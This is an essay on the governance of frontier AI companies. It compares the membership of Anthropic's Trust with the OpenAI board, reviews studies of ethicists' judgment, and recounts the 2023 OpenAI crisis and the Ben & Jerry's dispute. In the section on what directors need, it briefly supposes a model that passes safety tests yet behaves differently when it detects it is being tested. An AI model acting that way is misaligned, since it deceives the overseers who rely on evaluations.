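| Anthropic's Trust, September 2023 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Anthropic's Trust, October 2026 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation's board, November 2025 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

These groups are so small that one appointment can change a share by twenty points or more, but all four comparisons point the same way. Describing Anthropic's trustees as effective altruists was accurate in 2023 but is now out of date. The remaining link to effective altruism is still important, because Shah has chaired the Trust from the beginning and has helped choose every new trustee.

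### The directors the Trust has elected

The Trust has never appointed anyone from the movement to Anthropic's board. Its first appointee, in May 2024, was Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. He was the only director with a job in the movement.

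Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not state who had elected Liddell, but loops concluded that it must have been the Trust, since other shareholders had filled all the remaining seats. In April 2026 the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic cited his experience of bringing new medicines safely through a heavily regulated industry as the reason for his appointment.

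Narasimhan's arrival gave the Trust's directors a majority that lasted no more than about two months. Kreps resigned as a director in May, and Financial Express still listed no replacement for him in early November.

### How the trustees choose their successors

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Muehlhauser was on the board at the time. The sitting trustees have chosen all the later ones, which makes the Trust a self-perpetuating body. Morley and colleagues compare it to the board of a nonprofit hospital. OpenAI's nonprofit board also elects its new members.

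The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, though Morley and colleagues do not describe a right for the company to refuse a candidate. The trust agreement may add further conditions, but it was still undisclosed in late October, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

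A body like this tends to keep choosing members from the circle it started with, even if nobody intends it, because trustees look first among people whose judgment they already know. Anthropic's original search also asked for a deep understanding of AI's risks, and in 2023 a large share of the people who had spent years thinking about catastrophic AI risks worked in organisations that the movement had founded or funded. The terms narrow the field further, since trustees are paid for their time and service but receive no shares, so the job mostly attracts people who already care about the mission.

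Majority voting can let one circle of friends keep control of a board of trustees. Suppose four of five trustees belong to the circle and one of them leaves. The other three can outvote the one outsider and choose another friend, and they can do the same at every later vacancy. A circle with only three of the five seats is less secure, because when one member leaves, the remaining four trustees may split two against two. It can be sure of keeping the seat only if the departing member votes on the successor before leaving.

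Earlier in OpenAI's history, a board seat stayed within one professional circle. Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. He left in 2021, and Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, became a director the same year.

### Why Anthropic's circle changed

If trustees had a strong tendency to choose people from their own circle, it should have shown at Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Only Shah, Bahl and Robinson were left on the Trust, and all three had ties to the movement by the loose count. They elected Hastings to the board in May and made Fontaine a trustee in June, rather than filling the two empty seats with people like themselves.

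Anthropic's stated reasons for these appointments all concern expertise. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, Shah pointed to Fontaine's national security experience, and Dario Amodei said it would help the Trust guide decisions affecting the global balance of power. Shah recommended Cuéllar in January 2026 for his knowledge of law and international affairs at a time when governments were adopting AI quickly. Bernanke won the Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises, and Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help Anthropic anticipate AI's effects on workers. These reasons are sensible and reflect the company's growth from a research laboratory into a business that deals with armies, finance ministries and courts.

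The company's part in the selection probably mattered too. Fontaine said that his conversations with both Amodeis and the Trust had convinced him that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Candidates evidently meet the people they will oversee before they accept. This is normal for a board appointment, but it gives the founders a chance to form preferences among them. It may also favour people who would be useful to management. Anthropic announced that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research, which is work for the company rather than supervision of it.

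Reputation is a likely third cause, although Anthropic has not given it as one. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous donor, turned out to have committed a huge fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. OpenAI's crisis a year later made investors nervous about effective altruists on boards. Anthropic then began preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026. Choosing a former chair of the Federal Reserve as a trustee is much easier to explain to investors such as pension funds than choosing the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The timing fits this explanation, but the Trust may simply have wanted an economist.

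The shift is easy to exaggerate. The trustees had national security experience from the start, since Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The financial expertise added since then comes from a central banker, not an investor. No trustee has come from a business career, though the trustees have elected directors who have.

The Trust has lost its expertise in AI safety. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that the Trust was meant to consist of people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." But no trustee has been a professional AI safety researcher since Christiano left in April 2024. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted results, which is a different problem from whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's board of late 2025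 was better equipped in this respect because Kolter studies how to make AI systems resist attack and misuse.

All nine people who have served as trustees came from institutions based in the United States, and four of them came from large policy research institutes: RAND, the Center for a New American Security, Carnegie and Brookings. This is a narrow group to look after the interests of humanity, even if its members disagree about philosophy.

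### Google's council of 2019

Google tried the opposite approach, picking outsiders for their range of views. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-person panel that was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included Luciano Floridi, an academic philosopher at Oxford; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist; Dyan Gibbens, the founder of a drone company; and William Burns, a retired diplomat who was then president of Carnegie, a post Cuéllar later held.

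The dispute was mainly about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to Gibbens because of her company's military connections. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the panel within days. Google could drop James, which would have angered conservatives, or keep her against the wishes of many of its staff. Instead, on 4 April, nine days after the announcement, it abolished the whole council, which had never met.

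Google's council failed because Google had chosen all its members and could dismiss them all, not because of the philosopher on it. Management therefore had to settle every objection to a member. Because the council could only give advice, Google lost little by closing it. Anthropic's management cannot get rid of the Trust as easily, and complaints about a trustee go to the other trustees. The trustees still have a reason to choose eminent people whom few employees or politicians would object to, but such people may not stand up to the company. Anthropic's employees also have less influence than Google's had. A petition against a trustee would not be binding, and it is not yet clear whether the Class E shares would give employees a vote on the matter.

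## Do philosophers and effective altruists make better decisions?

If settling moral questions by argument and calculation improves judgment, philosophers and effective altruists might make good guardians even without much business experience. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can be a moral expert, and more recently researchers have tested philosophers.

### Moral expertise

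In the mid-twentieth century, many leading British philosophers denied that people could learn how to live from philosophy. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that wanting to do right is not enough, because values conflict. If a rich man overpays you by mistake, it would be honest to return the money but charitable to send it to famine relief. To decide well, Singer argued, people have to gather facts, work out which ones matter, combine them with a moral view and allow for their own interests. He thought someone who knows the moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks both the knowledge and the time.

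Singer's expert needs training, time and information, but a part-time trustee who depends on the company for information may have only the training.

David Archard replied that philosophers cannot claim special authority over common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by, because they ultimately anchor their own theories in those rules. He accepted that philosophers may be better at developing a complete set of moral judgments, but he thought that autonomy and democracy give other people reason not to defer to them. In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, Gordon (2014) rejected the argument from common-sense morality.

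Singer's later work suggests replying to Archard that common-sense morality contradicts itself. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, points out that most people would condemn someone who let a child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most do not condemn people who fail to give a similar sum to save a child abroad. A philosopher can expose the inconsistency, but Singer admits that anyone can escape his conclusion by accepting that it is fine to let the child drown. Few people would do so, but in less extreme cases philosophical training helps people notice that two beliefs conflict without helping them decide which to drop.

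Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defends a modest role for philosophers, in which they help the public make more informed choices while people go on disagreeing about how much weight each benefit and drawback deserves. Most philosophers claim more for their training. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what the expertise consists of, and they have an obvious interest in believing they have it.

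A philosopher on an AI company's board might notice that the company accepts a risk in one product that it rejects in another. Someone would still have to decide which policy to change, and a philosophy degree gives no one special authority to do that.

### How ethics professors behave

A mission guardian has to make moral judgments and act on them, sometimes against their own interests. Students tend to assume that a professional ethicist must have good character, according to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years studying whether ethics professors behave better than their colleagues.

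Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together 18 measures, mostly of everyday conduct. They and their collaborators sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, counted the cups audiences left behind at conferences, and looked up voting records. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails, other philosophers 59% and professors in other subjects 58%, differences that could easily be due to chance. All three groups voted about equally often. Ethicists did worse on one measure, since ethics books were about one and a half times as likely as other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. Two measures of charitable giving produced mixed results, and the other 15 showed no statistically significant difference.

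Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled all the measures except a survey of philosophers' opinions about ethicists in general. They counted bad behaviour in 20.8% of about 8,500 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of about 9,600 observations of other philosophers.

Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. In a 2009 survey, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly lower than the 45% among non-philosophers.

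*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an early account of that survey, offers several possible explanations. Moral reflection may lead people to the truth without making them act on it, or it may mostly help them justify what they already want to do. The second would be worse on a company's board, because a director who argues well and wants to avoid a quarrel with the chief executive can find better excuses for giving way.

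Two replications had similar results. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found that ethicists behaved no better overall, although they were more likely to be vegetarian. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in a study of the same name, contacted 4,482 professors in mainland China, received 368 usable replies, and found no significant difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues. Ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as professors outside philosophy, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about the subject.

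These averages can hide individuals who change their lives because of an argument. Singer tells of Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, who gave a kidney to a stranger after his ethics class discussed one of Singer's articles. Ian Ross, a former management consultant, earned $400,000 in 2014 and gave away 95% of it. Singer chose these examples because they are striking, so they do not show how often philosophy has this effect, but they do illustrate why ethics professors are a poor stand-in for effective altruists. A professor can study arguments about giving without acting on them, while many people join the effective altruism movement because they intend to act. Willingness to give up money helps a guardian resist financial pressure, but it does not make them a good judge of when to resist.

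### Whether training makes judgment steadier

If philosophers reason better about moral questions, irrelevant details should influence them less. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. In 2015, they looked for conditions under which expertise would help.

*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them for certain. Programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die.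 A second dilemma, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure.

Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when they read about deaths, but only 32% chose it when they read about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The wording should make no difference, because 200 saved out of 800 is the same as 600 dead. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so calculating the expected value would not have told participants which one to choose.

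Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took much longer, but the wording influenced them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on exactly these problems did no better.

The order of the questions mattered too. In one pair of dilemmas, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it by pushing a man into its path. When participants read about the switch first, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% when they read about the push first.

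Some psychologists think the different answers about the disease may be reasonable, because people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether participants read it first or second. But when a dilemma came second, the answers moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording.

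The results of a later study are slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five known biases. Overall, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Only laypeople responded differently when a question about diverting a shark mentioned the death of one fisherman instead of the rescue of five swimmers. One of the researchers later acknowledged that this result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running several tests.

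These experiments suggest that management could sway a board by how it words the options. Directors usually learn about a decision from management's papers, and management chooses whether to describe a delay as preventing harm or as withholding a useful product. If wording sways people who study such effects for a living, it will probably also sway a retired general or a banker. The board would be safer if someone independent of management reworded the main options before the directors voted.

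The studies cannot show whether philosophers make good directors. They compared philosophers with other academics or with the general public, never with company directors, so they give no reason to think a business executive would do better. Participants worked alone and answered within minutes, and the cases were invented, with known odds. A board can question experts and argue for weeks, but it rarely knows the odds. The studies of behaviour mostly covered small duties, such as answering emails. Schwitzgebel and Rust note that they did not test whether ethicists are better at resisting false ideology and authority, which is much closer to a guardian's job.

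### The effective altruists' record

Effective altruists paid attention to AI risk early, which counts in their favour, because a board that protects the public needs people who will follow an unfashionable argument. Semafor described in 2023 how they used money from Moskovitz and other donors to build a network of research organisations, forecasting centres and conferences on the subject.

But early concern about a risk does not guarantee good judgment about how to respond to it. Semafor reported, as an example of the movement's isolation, that many AI safety advocates feared AI would help bioterrorists but rarely drew on what others had already learned about handling biological threats.

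The most damaging evidence against the movement's judgment is its relationship with Sam Bankman-Fried. He followed a strategy called earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate the income. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. FTX secretly let Alameda use billions of dollars that belonged to the exchange's customers, and both companies collapsed in November 2022.

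Time reported in March 2023 that leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried, starting in 2018. Several of Alameda's early managers had quit that year, complaining of his dishonesty, careless accounting and refusal to accept normal financial controls. FTX did not exist yet, so nobody could have warned then about the theft of its customers' money. But the complaints were a good reason for the movement to keep its distance from Bankman-Fried, and it embraced him instead.

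Effective Ventures, the charity whose board included McCauley, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In December 2023 Zach Robinson, who ran the charity's American arm and was by then an Anthropic trustee, announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. That finding does not explain why people who had heard doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty continued to trust him.

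The philosophy's own share of the blame is harder to settle. Singer writes that many effective altruists value justice and fairness because they lead to better lives, not as rules that override everything else. Someone who values honesty the same way might decide that a large enough donation justifies a lie. MacAskill rejected that reasoning when FTX failed. He wrote that the movement had long stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral limits, and that Bankman-Fried had not listened if he had misused customers' money.

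Bankman-Fried also followed expected value further than most effective altruists would. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything good in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would keep taking it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets the expected value is 22% higher, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that anything is left. A director who reasoned this way about releasing a dangerous model would be a threat, even with good intentions and no financial stake.

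Bankman-Fried's crime does not show that effective altruists are less honest than other people. Investors with no connection to the movement trusted him too. The more useful lesson for choosing a board is that a close community trusted one of its own members too much. Semafor observed that he had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists while repeatedly ignoring established ways of judging risky investments.

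### Why a shared outlook matters

The jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, shows why a group of similar people can be a poor safeguard even if each of them is competent. Suppose five board members vote on a question that has a right answer, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

If the five always vote alike, they are right only 70% of the time, the same as one member alone. If they vote alike half the time and independently the other half, their accuracy is midway between 70% and what it would be if they always voted independently.

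| How often each of five members is right | How they vote | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independently | 83.7% |
| 70% | Alike half the time | 76.8% |
| 70% | Always alike | 70% |
| 65% | Independently | 76.5% |
| 40% | Independently | 31.7% |

Five board members who judge independently and are each right 65% of the time can make better decisions by majority vote than five abler members who always agree. A company that already has three effective altruists on its board may therefore gain more from a slightly less impressive outsider than from a brilliant fourth effective altruist.

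An empty seat also makes a correct majority less likely. Four independent members who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority in 65.2% of votes and split two against two in 26.5%. Anthropic's Trust had four members and an empty seat when the company sold its shares.

Board members who have had the same training, trust the same experts or read the same forecasts tend to make the same mistakes. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Tallinn told Semafor that it looked bad for AI risk, citing a poll on a prediction market website that Bankman-Fried and other effective altruist donors had backed. If a whole board relied on that website, one misleading poll could lead every member to the same wrong conclusion.

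The same applies to any other profession. Five venture capitalists may all underestimate a danger that has never cost them money, and five former officials may all overestimate what a government will do. Even a varied board loses much of its independence if every member relies on the chief executive for information. The members can still agree on the company's purpose, because the theorem is about whether they make the same mistakes in judging how to serve it.

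The theorem assumes that there is a right answer and that members vote without influencing one another, but directors on a real board talk before they vote. Discussion can correct one member's mistake or spread it to the rest of the board. It helps if members write down their own views before they hear the chair's.

### What the job requires beyond ethics

When the members of a group judge independently and each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right less often than any one of them. Adding more such members lowers the group's accuracy further, and a group of nine would decide correctly only 26.7% of the time. People can easily fall below 50% on a technical question if the evidence looks reassuring to anyone who does not understand it, and a group's diversity does not make up for that lack of knowledge.

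A board that oversees a frontier AI developer needs technical understanding above all. If a new model passes every safety test, the directors still have to ask whether the tests could have detected the danger and whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. They can hire advisers, but at least one director must know enough to recognise a poor answer.

Directors also need to know how to manage a crisis. Before they dismiss a chief executive or stop a major launch, they have to line up a successor, take legal advice and prepare an explanation for staff and investors. Even a board that is right about the danger can lose control of the company, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

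Finally, some directors must be able to read a balance sheet. If management claims that a three-month delay would ruin the company, the board has to check how much cash the company holds, which debts fall due and whether lenders could withdraw. A director who cares only about safety needs this skill as much as an investor does, because otherwise she cannot tell a real emergency from an excuse. Financial knowledge can also expose dishonesty. In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that the largest asset on Alameda's balance sheet was a digital token that FTX had created itself. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within ten days FTX was bankrupt.

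## What happened when such guardians used their power?

Two groups of mission guardians have openly defied a company's investors. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales of its ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and in November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Both attempts failed, and most of the guardians eventually lost their seats. Fried and Reiter blame this on the guardians' freedom from investor control. The events at OpenAI also support a different explanation, that the directors had too little power in practice.

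### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had full formal control of the company. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company, and investors had no vote on who the directors were. The company warned every investor that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission took precedence over profit. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion, according to Fried and Reiter, but it had no seat on the board.

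At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call and learned that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Four of the six directors (D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner) had decided to remove him. Four was a bare majority, so the other three needed the vote of Sutskever, the only one of them with equity in OpenAI. The four made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice.

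Accounts differ on how Brockman, who chaired the board and was not on the call, left OpenAI. Fried and Reiter write that he resigned in protest, while OpenAI later stated that the board had removed both him and Altman as directors. Each account is partly right, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, because the directors removed Brockman from the board and he then quit as OpenAI's president.

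The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI then told its staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communications, not malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. Employees still did not know what Altman had done.

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price without Altman. An employee who expected to sell $1 million of shares could lose much of that money because of a decision nobody had properly explained.

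Thrive and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. Microsoft publicly said it would work with the new leadership but privately pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission." That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose but a poor way to win over people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

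On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team, which gave OpenAI's staff a way to leave together. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

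The directors now risked controlling a company with almost no employees, and they agreed to take Altman back. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, counts four days from dismissal to reinstatement, while other accounts count five. The counts differ because the announcement came late on 21 November in San Francisco, when it was already 22 November in New York.

The agreement to reinstate Altman removed three directors, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. Altman and Brockman had already lost their seats on 17 November, so D'Angelo was the only director who remained. Fried and Reiter write that every director except D'Angelo stepped down, but this combines the two sets of departures. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board, and Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer.

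### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Later evidence points more towards a loss of trust than a fight over AI safety. Many early reports had described cautious directors trying to stop a chief executive from rushing out products.

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings the following March. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the previous board had accurately described its reasons in its public statement and had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

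WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without giving important stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected his removal to ease problems in the company's management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have only the company's summary. The board that commissioned the review had reasons to welcome its conclusions, because it had already decided to keep Altman and would not have wanted to hear that its predecessors had feared the company's products.

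In May 2024, Toner said that Altman was angry about a paper she had co-written, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's, and that he lied to other directors to push her off the board. She said the directors were by then already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. OpenAI did not reply to a request for comment from Fortune (2024). Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

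The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, according to Fried and Reiter. If directors cannot believe their chief executive, they cannot judge whether the products are safe, even if no particular product has worried them yet.

Several people known for their concern about safety left OpenAI in the following year. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sutskever left the company that month and Murati left in September, and both founded companies that could compete with it.

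### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of its brand. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board, under contracts that Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

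Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board looked after the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged that integrity. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for one of them to leave. They had much less authority than OpenAI's directors because they could not direct the company's money or staff.

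For two decades, both sides kept their quarrels private. In 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by their account, Unilever backed down.

The public conflict concerned Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman who had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. His licence covered Israel and the territories it had occupied beyond its 1967 borders. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in those territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue.

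On 19 July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the directors told NBC that this did not reflect their position. Fried and Reiter argue that the brand could not have left the settlements without leaving Israel altogether, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location.

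More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, shareholders brought a class action that a court later dismissed, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

The directors had tried to end sales of the ice cream in the West Bank. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell it indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed the directors' permission.

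The directors sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian organisations that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, or in other ways that benefit them.

The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever rejected the organisations Mittal chose, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that its first refusal was reasonable. That November the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken its promises and blocked statements about Gaza. They later added that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Fortune (2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said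 Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept 19.9% of it. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on independent directors' service and counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The three remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

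The former directors challenged the new rules in court. The brand's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, joined the lawsuit after losing its funding, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Unilever had stopped the payments in June 2025, accusing the trustees of resisting an audit. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes followed the merger agreement.

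On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments could go ahead. Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026).

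In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behaviour, appointing friends to the board and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer replied that Magnum was trying to intimidate her and destroy her character because she had defended Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is also suing for defamation. Magnum's claims are allegations in a bitter lawsuit, but any board that chooses its own members can be suspected of favouring friends.

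### The argument against insulated guardians

Fried and Reiter say the guardians at both companies caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors and also achieving the opposite of what they wanted. They trace the problem to incentives. A company can measure profit and reward a manager for raising it, but it cannot measure how much a director has benefited humanity and pay her accordingly. If investors cannot replace her either, she has little to lose personally from a decision that hurts the company, the mission or both. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened with ordinary directors, who answer to people with money at risk.

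This explains why guardians might be careless with investors' money, but not fully why they would defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors at Ben & Jerry's either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. The directors at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI depended on people they had angered. Unilever could transfer the rights to the ice cream, and OpenAI's staff could take their knowledge elsewhere. Directors who needed those people's confidence to keep their seats might have paid more attention to how those people would react.

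Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose mission can sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the guardians at the first two as fully insulated, because investors could not dismiss them, and Anthropic's as partly insulated, because of its override clause. They do not claim that insulated guardians always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

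### How strong is the evidence?

Both companies with fully insulated guardians had a crisis, but two companies are too few to establish how often such arrangements fail. If each had only an even chance of a crisis, both would still have one a quarter of the time. By the end of 2025, Ben & Jerry's had had such guardians for about 25 years and OpenAI for almost seven, which is about one crisis for every 16 years under these arrangements. Fried and Reiter also developed their theory from these two cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

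Successful interventions are harder to find than failures. Fried and Reiter's source for the Waterbury factory story is a legal complaint from 2022, 14 years after the event. Guardians may have prevented other bad decisions without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

The claim that OpenAI's directors made the company less safe depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Altman would still have been in charge, but OpenAI might have kept more of its cautious directors and researchers. Toner might have lost her seat anyway, since by her account Altman was already trying to remove her. The crisis probably hastened Sutskever's departure, because he had voted against Altman and then had to work under him. The evidence that it hastened Murati's is weaker, since she stayed for another ten months. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

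Their departures may also have helped safety elsewhere. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever named his new company Safe Superintelligence. The nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity, so a loss to OpenAI was not necessarily a loss to the mission. But more companies competing to build powerful AI could make everyone less safe, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

WilmerHale's conclusion that safety did not motivate the dismissal also poses a problem for the argument. Fried and Reiter reply that the result was the same whatever the directors' motives. That is a good answer about the danger to investors, although the danger passed and the employee share sale went through in early 2024. It is a weaker answer about the mission, because directors who were not trying to change OpenAI's approach to safety cannot have failed to change it. But they did want a chief executive they could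 trust and oversee, and they ended up restoring Altman and losing their own seats.

The Ben & Jerry's directors failed to stop sales in the West Bank, but they won promises worth at least $25 million for human rights work and Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter count this as a cost the directors imposed on Unilever, though the directors could fairly count it as a modest success for their cause.

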